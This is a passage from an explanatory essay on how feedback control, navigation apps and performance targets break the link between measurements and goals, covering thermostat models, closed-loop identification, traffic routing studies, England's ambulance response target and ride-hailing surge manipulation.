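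The correlation between D and P weakens as control improves. Since P = O + D and O is uncorrelated with P, the covariance of D and P equals the variance of P. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In Kennaway's run, the controller reduced the disturbance by a factor of 23.2, which gives a correlation of 1/23.2, or 0.043. A controller ten times better would lower the correlation to 0.004.

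These results are a problem for methods that infer causes from correlations. Many of these methods assume "faithfulness", which roughly means that causes show up as correlations unless several effects cancel exactly. Exact cancellation is unlikely in most systems, but a controller keeps adjusting its output until the effects cancel.

An experimenter can still detect the controller by disturbing the system. If somebody opens a window in winter and the room stays warm, something is probably compensating for the cold air. The experimenter can then look for whatever changed when the window opened, such as the furnace's output. Kennaway recommends this procedure, known as the Test for the Controlled Variable, for studying living things, which also hold many variables steady.

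### Reconstructing the temperature from outside

An observer without an indoor thermometer might try to calculate the temperature from the heating and the weather. Kennaway tested a similar idea by splitting the disturbance into D₀, which the observer can measure, and D₁, which the observer cannot. D₁ accounted for only 10 percent of the disturbance's variance, and the controller's sensor was exact.

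The observer estimates P as O + D₀, which equals P − D₁, where D₁ is the unmeasured disturbance. In the simulation, the controller held P to a standard deviation of 0.046, while D₁ had a standard deviation of 0.318, about seven times as much. The estimate therefore consisted almost entirely of −D₁. Its correlation was −0.990 with D₁ and only 0.132 with the true P. With better control, P would vary even less and the estimate would be worse.

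### Lost correlation and lost performance

The room from the sensor-noise example, where readings are typically wrong by two degrees, shows why a weak correlation can be a good sign. The last column compares each minute's heating with the room's temperature one minute later.

| Gain | Typical error of the room | Correlation of reading and temperature | Correlation of heating and later temperature |
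|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.80 degrees | 0.67 | −0.37 |
| 0.39 | 1.60 degrees | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.80 degrees | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2.24 degrees | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The sensor is equally accurate in all four rows. Its readings correlate least with the temperature at the best gain, 0.39, because the temperature then varies least and sensor noise makes up more of the variation in the readings. Choosing the controller whose readings follow the temperature most closely would mean choosing the worst one.

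The heater's effect is also the same in every row, since one degree of heating always makes the room one degree warmer than it would have been. But if the gain is too low, the room tends to be cold even after the controller has heated it, so the correlation between heating and temperature is negative and heating seems to cool the room. If the gain is too high, the controller overshoots and the correlation is positive. At the best gain the correlation is exactly zero, because any other value would mean the controller could reduce the error by reacting more strongly or more weakly.

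This resembles the outcome Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, in which strict selection removes the correlation between proxy and goal but the goal keeps improving.

Control can also fail while the correlation survives. In Kennaway's example, a candle near a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat responds to the candle's heat by turning the heating down. If the candle always adds 3 degrees at the sensor, the reading still correlates perfectly with the temperature of the room, but the thermostat keeps the room 3 degrees too cold.

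Testing whether a controller works requires checking the goal itself. In Friedman's account, the Federal Reserve kept inflation low, so the missing correlation between money and inflation did no harm. The Bank of England needed its money-demand relationship to set interest rates, so that relationship's breakdown in 1972–73 was harmful.

### Fitting a model to a running system

A missing correlation causes trouble when an engineer needs it to learn how a system works. Engineers often have to fit models to data from a plant whose controller they cannot switch off, for safety or production reasons. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives an example in which no amount of such data can show how the plant works.

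Their example works as follows for a room with a perfect sensor. Let a be the share of a temperature deviation that would remain after a minute without heating, b the effect of one degree of commanded heating, and k the gain. The share that remains with the controller running is a − bk. At a gain of 0.5, very different rooms produce the same data:

| Share remaining without heating (a) | Effect of heating (b) | Share remaining at gain 0.5 | Share remaining at gain 0.25 |
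|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 degree | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 0.6 degrees | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | 0 degrees | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the heater has no effect. An engineer with unlimited data recorded at a gain of 0.5 could not rule this out, even if they knew the gain. Knowing *a* would help, because they would then only have to estimate *b*.

Gustavsson and colleagues show that a method that uses only the correlations between input and output, without assuming which causes which, can give a definite but wrong answer, returning the inverse of the controller instead of a model of the plant.

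The same thing happens in the room with the noisy sensor. Suppose an engineer uses the log from the controller with the best gain to fit a line to the change in each reading against the heating. The slope implies that one degree of heating warms the room by 2.56 degrees (1/0.39, the inverse of the gain), but the true figure is 1. The estimate is too high because the controller heats more when the sensor happens to read too low, and the next reading would then tend to be higher even without heating.

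Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, attribute bias of this kind to the correlation between the input and the noise in the output. They show how an engineer can avoid it by choosing a suitable noise model. An engineer who instead trusted the figure of 2.56 from the controller's log and reduced the heating accordingly would lower the effective gain to 0.15, and the room's typical error would rise from 1.60 to 1.97 degrees.

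### What sloppy control reveals

*Control and Correlation*, a post on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, describes a driver who holds a steady speed over hills, so that the speed correlates with neither the accelerator nor the slope. The post suggests that imperfect control leaks some information, but leaves open whether any technique could use it to recover the causes.

Ordinary regression can do so in some cases. Shalizi (2021), in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, considers a homeowner who measures the outdoor temperature X each morning and sets the cooling C to keep the indoor temperature Y at y₀:

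- C = X − y₀ + ε₁
- Y = X − C + ε₂

Here ε₁ is the owner's error in measuring and adjusting, and ε₂ is chance variation indoors. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = y₀ − ε₁ + ε₂, so Y is unrelated to the weather. But a regression of Y on both X and C gives the correct effects, +1 for the weather and −1 for the cooling. In effect, it compares days when the weather was the same but the owner happened to choose different settings.

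The regression needs much more data if the owner is careful. The standard error of the estimated cooling effect is about the standard deviation of ε₂ divided by that of ε₁ and by the square root of the number of days. If these standard deviations are 1 degree and 0.5 degrees, 100 days of data give a standard error of 0.2. If the standard deviation of the owner's errors is only 0.05 degrees, the same precision takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and if the owner makes no errors, the regression cannot estimate the effect.

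The owner in Shalizi's example reacts only to the weather, so the cooling is independent of chance variation indoors. This keeps the regression unbiased but leaves that variation uncorrected. Kennaway makes the same objection to controllers that calculate their output from measured disturbances, because any disturbance they don't measure still affects the controlled variable. A feedback controller corrects for such disturbances, but this makes its output depend on them.

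### Test signals

The standard remedy is to add variation that does not depend on the system's state. Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* quotes Rowe's advice that people who do not know which way to turn a steering wheel should borrow a car, find an open field, turn the wheel at random and see what happens.

Rowe was writing about Sweden, where the central bank raised interest rates because it feared financial instability, and inflation then fell. Because the bank was not responding to inflation, the increase was a little like a random change in rates. But it was only one change, and other things could have lowered inflation at the same time.

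Engineers can repeat the test as often as they like. In the room with the noisy sensor, the controller could keep its gain of 0.39 and add random heating or cooling, typically half a degree, every minute. Nothing else in the room depends on this test signal, so engineers can estimate the heater's effect from the signal's correlation with the next reading. After one day, or 1,440 tests, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.14. The test would raise the room's typical error from 1.60 to 1.72 degrees.

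Another option is to switch between controllers. Gustavsson and colleagues show that two suitable controllers are enough if the system has one input and one output. For example, switching the room with the perfect sensor from a gain of 0.5 to 0.25 would separate the three possibilities in the table. A single controller can also work if it is complex enough compared with the process. But the engineer has to know beforehand how complex the process is, because they cannot confirm it from the data afterwards.

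Feedback reduces the variation engineers use to learn about a system, but an experiment with feedback can still be more informative than one without it. Gustavsson and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must account for limits on how much the output may vary during the experiment, which safety or production usually imposes. For a simple process with such a limit, they found that the most informative experiment includes feedback, except in a special case where an experiment without it does equally well. They recommend using feedback to make the output as steady as possible and then adding a test signal until the output varies as much as the limit allows. However, designing a controller that keeps the output this steady requires a good model of the process, which the experiment is supposed to provide.

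### Bursts in adaptive controllers

An adaptive controller estimates the properties of a system while controlling it, and keeps updating its own settings. The estimator needs variation in the input signals, called excitation, in order to learn, and good control reduces that variation. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely used estimation methods can cause bursts, in which the system suddenly swings widely and then settles.

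A burst can happen in the room with the perfect sensor if the controller has to estimate its heater's strength. The controller measures the deviation from the set temperature and divides it by the estimated strength to decide how much heating to command. While the room is steady, the commands are tiny, and small disturbances can gradually shift the estimate without visible effect.

If the estimate drifts down to 40 percent of the true strength, the controller applies 2.5 times the correction needed, so every deviation comes back 1.5 times as large in the other direction. If the estimate stayed there, a deviation of 0.1 degrees would grow to 5.8 degrees in ten minutes. But the large swings produce large heating commands, whose effects stand out from the disturbances. The estimate then improves, the room becomes steady, and the drift can begin again.

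Tsakalis (1997) proved in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that a broad class of estimators can produce large errors even when disturbances are very small. For example, a heater might have strength 1 and a designer who allows estimates of up to 2. During a calm period the controller never commands more than 0.01 degrees, and a disturbance happens to add the same amount as each command, so the heater looks twice as strong as it is. Any estimator that finds the right strength from clean data will settle on 2, because these data are identical to clean data from a heater of strength 2.

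When the weather changes and the controller commands 5 degrees, its prediction is wrong by 5 degrees. Making the disturbance limit 100 times smaller would not prevent this, because the commands during the calm period could shrink by the same factor. The worst possible error depends almost entirely on the range of allowed strengths and the size of the largest command. The proof shows how bad a burst can get, but not how often real disturbances would follow this pattern.

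The heater itself can also change during a calm period. The estimator receives no useful data during that time, so it keeps its old value, and the error appears when the controller next has to supply a lot of heat. Even slow ageing causes this error if the calm period is long enough.

Tsakalis traces the bursts to what these estimators minimise, not to their particular method. The estimator is meant to estimate the heater's strength accurately, but nobody can observe the true strength directly, so it minimises a proxy, the difference between the predicted and measured effects of heating. Good control makes this difference small for almost any estimate, so a small difference no longer means that the estimate is accurate.

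Anderson's remedy is to use input signals with rich spectra, which vary at many frequencies. Another remedy is a dead zone, which stops the estimator from learning when the prediction error is below a threshold. According to Tsakalis, dead zones partly help if the system's properties are constant, but cannot guarantee a limit on the bursts if those properties change. Very strong feedback can also reduce the errors, but it makes the controller less robust. Tsakalis thought it unlikely that any adaptive controller could give practical guarantees against large errors without some condition on how much its inputs vary.

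### The causal subtypes

In the noisy-sensor example, the weaker correlation fits the shared-cause subtype. The room's true temperature affects both the sensor reading and the occupants' comfort. When the controller holds the temperature nearly constant, most of the remaining variation in the readings is noise, so they correlate only weakly with comfort. The occupants are still better off, as the courier depot was with its early departures.

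Bursting is closer to the intermediary subtype. A wrong estimate of the heater's strength normally produces a prediction error, which is the difference between predicted and actual heating. The controller issues only tiny commands, which keeps this error close to zero whatever the estimate is. The estimator depends on the link between wrong estimates and prediction errors, so here losing that link can later ruin the control.

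Putting a heater beside the thermostat to bring the reading up to the set value is metric manipulation. If the heater ends up there by accident, like Kennaway's candle, the physical effect is the same, but the case is an ordinary measurement fault. One could also call the deliberate case an intermediary one, because the heater warms the air around the sensor and that air raises the reading. The thermometer under the cold tap is ambiguous in the same way, and moving the sensor fixes the problem under either label.

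Feedback can also interfere with Garrabrant's test for the causal variant, which compares ordinary records with the results of an intervention. In records from a house with a good thermostat, days with higher fuel use are no warmer indoors. If the owner disconnected the thermostat and burned more fuel by hand, the house would get warmer. The records differ from the result of the intervention because a controller was already acting during the recorded period.

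## What happens to travel-time estimates when drivers act on them?

A navigation app changes the traffic it measures because drivers act on its advice, much as a furnace changes the temperature its thermostat reads. The route-choice studies in Beijing, Chengdu and Seoul left out this effect because they replayed recorded speeds.

### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

Suppose 1,000 people drive to work every morning on either road A or road B. Each road takes 10 + n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. On Monday, 600 take A and 400 take B, so a navigation app correctly measures 16 minutes on A and 14 on B. It recommends B for Tuesday. If everyone follows the advice, B takes 20 minutes. Moving only 100 drivers from A to B would have made both roads take 15 minutes.

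The 14-minute estimate was correct for a road with 400 drivers, but the advice raised the number to 1,000. Better sensors would not have helped, because the measurements contained no noise.

Road A was empty on Tuesday and would have taken 10 minutes, so the app recommends it for Wednesday. Everyone takes it, and the trip takes 20 minutes. This pattern repeats indefinitely. Before anyone used the app, the average trip took 15.2 minutes.

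The amount of harm the app causes depends on its adoption rate, the share of drivers who follow its advice. In the table, the other drivers keep splitting 60 to 40 between A and B.

| Adoption rate | Drivers on A and B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 and 400 every day | 15.2 minutes |
| 10% | 540 and 460 every day | 15.0 minutes |
| 30% | 420 and 580 one day, 720 and 280 the next | 15.5 minutes |
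| 50% | 300 and 700 one day, 800 and 200 the next | 16.3 minutes |
| 100% | all on one road, then all on the other | 20 minutes |

The app helps if fewer than a sixth of drivers follow it. Above that share, B becomes the slower road whenever the app recommends it, and the average trip takes longer than without the app.

The swings are smaller if drivers respond gradually. Suppose m drivers switch to the faster road for every minute of difference in travel time. If A has e drivers too many, it is e/50 minutes slower than B, and the next day's excess is (1 − m/50)·e. With m = 25, the number of drivers on A goes from 600 to 550 to 525 and settles at 500. With m = 75, it overshoots to 450, rises to 525 and also settles at 500. With m = 100, it keeps alternating between 600 and 400, and above 100 the swings grow. This is the same equation as for the room with the feedback controller, with m/50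 as the gain, and the system also becomes unstable at a gain of 2.

Old data lower that limit. With m = 50 and fresh data, the roads balance after one day. If the data are a day older, the number of drivers on A cycles through 600, 600, 500, 400, 400 and 500.

### Oscillation on parallel highways

Real drivers can change their route on the way, while the traffic around them is changing too. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modelled this for two parallel highways on which cars arrive at a constant rate λ. Let r be the share of drivers who choose highway 1, and z the amount by which traffic on highway 2 is denser. When both highways are congested, cars leave each of them at the same fixed maximum rate, which gives

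- dz/dt = (1 − 2r)λ
- dr/dt = r(1 − r)z

According to the second equation, drivers keep shifting to highway 1 as long as highway 2 is denser. By the time the densities are equal, most drivers are choosing highway 1, so it keeps filling and becomes denser than highway 2. The quantity z²/2 − λ·ln(r(1 − r)) stays constant, so the swings never shrink. If 90 percent of drivers choose highway 1 when the densities are equal, only 10 percent will choose it the next time they are equal.

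In free-flowing traffic, more cars leave a highway per minute when it is fuller. This acts like friction, so the system settles. Bianchin and Pasqualetti prove that a congested system can also settle if the rate at which drivers react to congestion is suitably regulated. App companies could influence that rate through how often they update their recommendations.

They also compared the model with sensor data from two Southern California freeways, SR 60 and I-10, for Friday, March 6, 2020, and found it consistent with the traffic. One day of data from two roads is weak evidence that apps caused the oscillation, because traffic density rises and falls for many other reasons.

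Frequent rerouting can slow a vehicle down even when it reroutes only to avoid obstacles. In the simulations in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing* (2025), trips took 19 seconds on clear roads and 36 seconds when obstacles blocked some roads and the vehicles waited. When the vehicles rerouted without a memory of the obstacles, trips took 105 seconds, and each vehicle recalculated its route almost ten times. When they rerouted with memory, trips took 32 seconds.

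### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (2020) set out a general theory of forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect. As *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out, a forecast of light traffic attracts drivers, which can make the forecast wrong.

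The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting futile, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. Three later scholars replied that a forecast can still match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, without sudden jumps.

The two roads show why the condition matters. If all 1,000 drivers take whichever road the app forecasts to be faster, even by a second, a tiny change in the forecast can move all of them from one road to the other, and any forecast that one road will be faster is wrong. Now suppose that drivers respond gradually. When the app forecasts no difference, 600 of them take A, perhaps for the view, and 50 of them switch to B for each minute that A is forecast to be slower. If the app forecasts that A will be d minutes slower, A will actually be 2 − d minutes slower. The forecast is correct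 if d = 2 − d, so the app should forecast a difference of 1 minute. Then 550 drivers take A, which takes 15.5 minutes, and 450 take B, which takes 14.5.

An app that repeats the latest measurement would not reach this forecast. It would first forecast the measured difference of 2 minutes, and drivers would respond by switching roads until the travel times were equal. It would then forecast no difference, and the 2-minute difference would return. If each minute of forecast difference moved only 25 drivers, the same method would settle on a forecast of 1 minute 20 seconds.

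The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sorts methods partly by which of two targets they aim for. A performatively stable model is still the best fit after people have reacted to it. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error of all possible models when each is judged on the outcomes it causes. The two can differ, for instance if some forecasts make traffic easier to predict.

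The accuracy of a travel-time forecast is only a proxy for what the designer wants, which is short trips. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always produce forecasts that match their outcomes by demanding statistical standards, but it warns that such forecasts are not always desirable, because a forecaster might do better by steering the outcome. In the example, the correct forecast of 1 minute leads to an average trip of 15.05 minutes, while a false forecast of 2 minutes would balance the roads and save the average driver 3 seconds.

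### User equilibrium and system optimum

Even a perfectly steady app can leave drivers with longer trips than necessary. In a *user equilibrium*, all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route is faster, so nobody can save time by switching alone. In the *system optimum*, the distribution of drivers across routes minimizes a network-wide measure, such as average travel time.

On roads A and B, the equilibrium and the split with the lowest average travel time are the same, with 500 drivers on each road. They differ if B is instead a wide but roundabout road that always takes 20 minutes. Road A is then faster until all 1,000 drivers use it, when it also takes 20 minutes. If 500 of them took B, A would take 15 minutes and the average would be 17.5. The ratio of the two averages, here about 1.14, is the *price of anarchy*.

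The mathematician Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that a new road can make the user equilibrium worse for everybody. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, give his original numbers. Six cars drive from a start to a finish, either through X or through Y. With n cars on a road, the times in minutes are:

| Road | Time |
|---|---|
| Start to X | 10n |
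| X to finish | 50 + n |
| Start to Y | 50 + n |
| Y to finish | 10n |
| New road from X to Y | 10 + n |

Without the new road, three cars take each route and need 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. When the new road opens, a driver on the X route can go from X to Y and then to the finish in 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, so he switches. His car slows the road from Y to the finish, and the three drivers on the Y route now need 93 minutes. One of them also switches to the new road and needs 92. Each of the three routes then has two cars and takes 92 minutes, and anyone who switched alone would need at least 93.

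Both drivers had correct estimates and saved time by switching, but all six now drive 9 minutes longer than before. They would save those 9 minutes if everyone ignored the new road.

Bittihn and Schadschneider tested whether the paradox still occurs under more realistic conditions, using simulations with individual cars and random variation. Drivers relied on their own past trips in one version and on predictions like those from a navigation app in another. Both kinds of information led traffic to the user equilibrium, including in networks where the new road made trips longer. The new road helped when traffic was sparse.

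### A queue outside the estimate

Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) found a more serious harm in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* by including a limit on how many cars can enter a road. In their example, a short road can carry 900 cars an hour and a longer one 1,800. Without an app, a third of drivers take the short road.

With 1,500 cars an hour, the app mostly helps. Average travel time is lowest when 27.5 percent of drivers follow it, and at 29.6 percent and above, both roads take the same time. According to the model's formulas, moving from no adoption to the best rate saves about 41 seconds per trip, and going past that rate adds only a quarter of a second.

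At 2,100 cars an hour, the short road reaches its capacity when about 15 percent of drivers follow the app. If more do, some cars cannot enter and wait on the access road. If drivers always take the route the app shows as faster, the formulas give the same split for any adoption rate above 42 percent, with about 1,285 cars an hour trying to enter the short road and 815 taking the long one. The queue then grows by 385 cars an hour while the long road is less than half full.

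Drivers still choose the short road when there is a queue because the model's app compares only travel times on the two roads, which don't include waiting on the access road. The app never shows more than 7 minutes for the short road, however long the queue gets. A real app with data from the access road could include part of this wait.

Toso and colleagues prove that traffic in their model always settles into one equilibrium, whereas traffic on congested highways oscillates in Bianchin and Pasqualetti's model. One difference is that drivers in Toso's model respond directly to current travel times, while in the other model their preferences build up over time, so they keep choosing a highway after it has lost its advantage. Traffic can also be bad at a stable equilibrium, since the queue in Toso's equilibrium grows without limit.

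### Simulated cities

In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a day in December 2020 on 45,000 road segments in Salt Lake City. They randomly selected as many vehicles as there had been requests to Google Maps, gave them the fastest route at departure, and left the rest on their usual routes. The vehicles given the fastest route saved 6.5 percent of their travel time on average, and those whose route changed saved 12.5 percent.

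These savings cover only the drivers who received advice, so they do not show whether everyone else gained or lost. The simulation also did not raise adoption above its actual level, and traffic was light because of the pandemic. But some of the usual routes may already have come from a navigation app, in which case the true benefit is larger.

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They varied the share of drivers using a navigation service from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Trips were based on GPS data, and the users' routes came from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations. The researchers ran each simulation ten times, with a different random choice of users each time.

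The study measured carbon dioxide emissions and *route diversity*, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used. The table shows the results in heavy traffic, with ranges across the services.

| City | Route diversity at full adoption | Emissions as adoption rises | Share of emissions on major roads, from no to full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% lower | Lowest at 70–80% adoption | 18% → 36% |
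| Milan | 3.8–6.9% lower | With Google Maps and TomTom, 19–22% lower at full adoption | 10% → 26% |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% lower | Lowest at 20–70%, then higher than with no adoption for four services | 26% → 34% |

In Rome, compared with no adoption, high adoption raised emissions by 9.1 percent for Bing Maps, 4.6 percent for Mapbox, 2.2 percent for Google Maps and 0.5 percent for TomTom's fastest route. TomTom's eco-routing, which also considers fuel, followed the same general pattern, so a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so once many cars take it.

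In Milan, the main exception, Google Maps and TomTom reduced emissions all the way to full adoption, although route diversity fell. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in which roads receive the extra traffic. The services moved cars to several lightly used major roads in Milan, but to a few already busy ones in Rome. Their tests on an artificial grid fit this explanation. With a single stream of traffic, emissions kept falling as drivers converged on fewer roads, but the benefit levelled off when two streams crossed in the middle.

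The simulated services based their routes on typical traffic and did not react to the traffic they created, so the study cannot show oscillation. A live app might steer some drivers away from roads that had become too full, but Cornacchia and colleagues expect continual feedback to concentrate traffic further.

Residents who complain about navigation apps are usually concerned about side streets. In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) simulated the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel city roads. With no app users, most drivers stayed on the freeway although the city roads were faster. As app use rose, more drivers left the freeway, and at about 17 percent app use all three routes took equally long. This put extra traffic on city roads with stop signs and traffic lights, which were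 not designed for it. In *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes (2022) also concludes that such routing spread congestion through the network.

Whether apps spread traffic out or concentrate it depends partly on what drivers would do without them. In the I-210 simulation, nearly all drivers without the app take the freeway, so the app spreads them out. In the Italian simulations, drivers without the app already take many different routes, because the model multiplies their expected time on each road by a random factor between 1 and 5, and the app reduces traffic's variety by removing that variation. Cornacchia and colleagues got similar results with upper limits of 3 and 7, but all three settings assume that drivers' mistakes scatter them rather than sending them all to the best-known road.

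The best adoption rate varies. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics on a transportation network* (2024) found that traffic flowed best when 30 to 60 percent of drivers used live routing. In a model borrowed from epidemiology, congestion spread least at 40 percent. The Italian benefits mostly levelled off or disappeared between 60 and 80 percent adoption.

### Google's trial in ten cities

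Google has since tested on real roads whether different advice can reduce congestion. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe a six-month trial in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 road segments that were often congested and added a penalty to them in the Google Maps route search. The app then favoured alternatives with a similar travel time and similar kinds of road. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2 percent of observed trips.

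The changed routing was on for a whole city one day and off the next. Randomly assigning individual drivers would have understated the effect, because drivers who stay on a congested road also get a faster trip when others leave it.

Speeds on the chosen segments rose by a median of around 2 percent. On all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, they rose by about 0.35 percent, or 0.5 percent at peak times. The figure for all affected segments matters more, because diverting cars from one road can slow traffic on others. In Atlanta, speeds on the Downtown Connector rose by 3.3 percent as Google Maps moved drivers to the I-285 ring road, according to Engadget's *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*.

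The diverted drivers' new routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026). iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* describes how some drivers in San Francisco lost time when the app moved them from Highway 101 to Interstate 280, while those who stayed on 101 drove slightly faster.

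The example with the roundabout road shows how so few diversions can help. If all 1,000 drivers are on road A and 20 move to road B, those 20 lose no time and the other 980 each save 12 seconds.

The trial gives better evidence that coordinated advice works than the simulations do, but the gains were small and Google ran the test on its own product. Comparing neighbouring days cannot reveal changes that take months, such as faster roads attracting more drivers. Alexandre Bayen, one of the researchers, told reporters that the team had kept the changes marginal partly to avoid this. Google extrapolated from the measured changes to estimate that emissions savings could reach thousands of tons per city per year.

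Google has not said whether it told the cities in advance, according to unwire.hk. California's legislature has passed AB 2015, a bill that would require the state to study how navigation apps affect highways and local roads and to report by 2028. As of September 2026, the governor had not decided whether to sign it.

### The app's advice or the drivers' goals?

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention. On that view, the jam on road B is an example of the causal variant, like the windmills that slow the wind. Garrabrant's test gives the same answer, because the trip does take 14 minutes on days when 400 drivers happen to take B, and the estimate fails only once the app recommends the road.

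This failure doesn't depend on drivers having their own goals. If a control centre steered 1,000 empty cars onto whichever road had been faster the day before, they would jam the two roads in the same way.

The gap between user equilibrium and system optimum has a different cause, which is that each driver ignores the delay he causes to others. The gap appears even without an app, as in Bittihn and Schadschneider's simulations of drivers who relied on memory, though an app can bring drivers to the equilibrium sooner. The control centre could avoid the lost time by sending half its cars on the longer route.

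*Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that traffic forecasters and drivers are not adversaries, which leaves more options for dealing with the problem. A company can learn from past traffic how much an alternative road slows down when drivers divert to it, and selfish drivers gain if the company gets this right. Residents who report false jams to keep cars off their street, by contrast, gain when the forecast is wrong.

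The drivers' goals limit what an app can achieve through advice. To reach the system optimum in the roundabout example, 500 drivers would have to accept a 20-minute trip when they could take road A in 15. Many would ignore the app or switch to another one. If the app sent only 250 drivers the long way, each would give up 2.5 minutes, and the average trip would still get three quarters of the maximum time saving. Çolak, Lima and González reached a similar conclusion for centrally planned routes in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*. They found that giving moderate weight to the common good was enough to save a significant amount of time.

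## How do people game the metrics of traffic, dispatch and recommendation platforms?

Some people deliberately distort what a platform measures because the measurement determines who gets a job, how much a ride costs or whose posts people see. These are cases of the adversarial variant. Drivers who all take the faster road also make a navigation app's estimate wrong, but they do so unintentionally. The best-documented adversarial case comes from a public service that, like the courier depot, dispatches vehicles.

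### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

In the late 1990s, the government told England's ambulance services to reach 75 percent of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes by March 2001. The target was meant to save lives, and the official estimate was up to 1,800 a year among heart-attack patients under 75. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) cites a Scottish study of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. Only 6 percent survived to leave hospital, and the study estimated that 8 percent would have survived if help had arrived within 8 minutes, and 10 percent if it had arrived within 5.

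A patient's chances of survival fall gradually with time, but under the target a response in 7 minutes 59 seconds counted as a success and one in 8 minutes 1 second as a failure, even if the patient lived.

From 2002, the government gave each ambulance trust, the local body that runs the service, a public rating of zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65 percent of category A calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive could lose their job. The number of trusts that met the target rose from 3 out of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05. Less urgent calls had no 8-minute target, and only one trust reached 75 percent of them within 8 minutes in any of these years.

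Part of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that one service had "corrected" response times of over 8 minutes to under 8. They then examined the records of every English trust and found signs of the same practice in about a third.

The inspectors looked for bunching. In an accurate log, the number of calls declines fairly smoothly as response times get longer, with no jump at 8 minutes. The inspectors fitted a line to the counts between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the log.

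Suppose a trust receives 1,000 category A calls and reaches 700 within 8 minutes and 80 more in the ninth minute. If staff change 60 of those 80 times to just under 8 minutes, the trust reports 76 percent and meets the target, but the log now has only 20 calls in the ninth minute. The altered calls also inflate the prediction because they fall in the minute used to make it, so the test is better at detecting a jump than at measuring its size.

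Bunching can also have an innocent cause. One trust's log spiked at every full minute because staff had rounded many of the times they entered by hand.

A trust can also cheat without causing a jump. If the trust in the example started its clock 30 seconds late on every call, about 40 more calls would count as on time, and the counts in the log would still decline smoothly. An audit in 2006 found that 6 of the 31 trusts had not recorded times accurately. Some started the clock late, some did not synchronise the clocks in the control room and the ambulances, and some changed a call's category afterwards to fit the time achieved.

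The inspectors estimated that corrections raised a trust's reported performance by at most 6 percent, while reported performance had risen by up to 20 percent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real. However, the 6 percent does not include gains from starting the clock late or changing a call's category. The share of emergency calls placed in category A varied fivefold among trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues chose the category to suit the target, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

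Managers gained most directly from the false records because they kept their ratings and jobs. Many patients also benefited because their ambulances did arrive sooner. Rural patients may have lost out because some trusts allegedly moved ambulances to towns, where they could reach more calls within 8 minutes.

The target also led services to waste vehicles. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) reports that services sent several vehicles to one call and then stood the surplus ones down. From April 2011, the target became one of a range of indicators. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a later redesign that gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening and added targets for less urgent patients. The redesign also set a shared target for ambulances and hospitals to give 90 percent of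 stroke patients a brain scan or clot-dissolving treatment within three hours of the emergency call. After pilots, Sir Bruce Keogh, the medical director of NHS England, said the changes would end the culture of "hitting the target but missing the point". An independent evaluation of the pilots was positive, but trusts may take longer than a pilot lasts to find ways around a new standard.

### Drivers who log off together

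Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft raise fares when requests outnumber available drivers. This "surge pricing" is meant to attract drivers and make some riders wait, so that supply meets demand again. The companies use the number of drivers with the app switched on as a proxy for supply.

In 2019, WJLA, a television station near Washington, D.C., reported in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* that drivers at the airport switched off their apps together several times a night. The waiting lot held 120 to 150 drivers. When the fare rose after a minute or two, they switched the apps back on and took it. They complained that the companies paid too little, and one said that Uber kept 35 to 40 percent of the fare.

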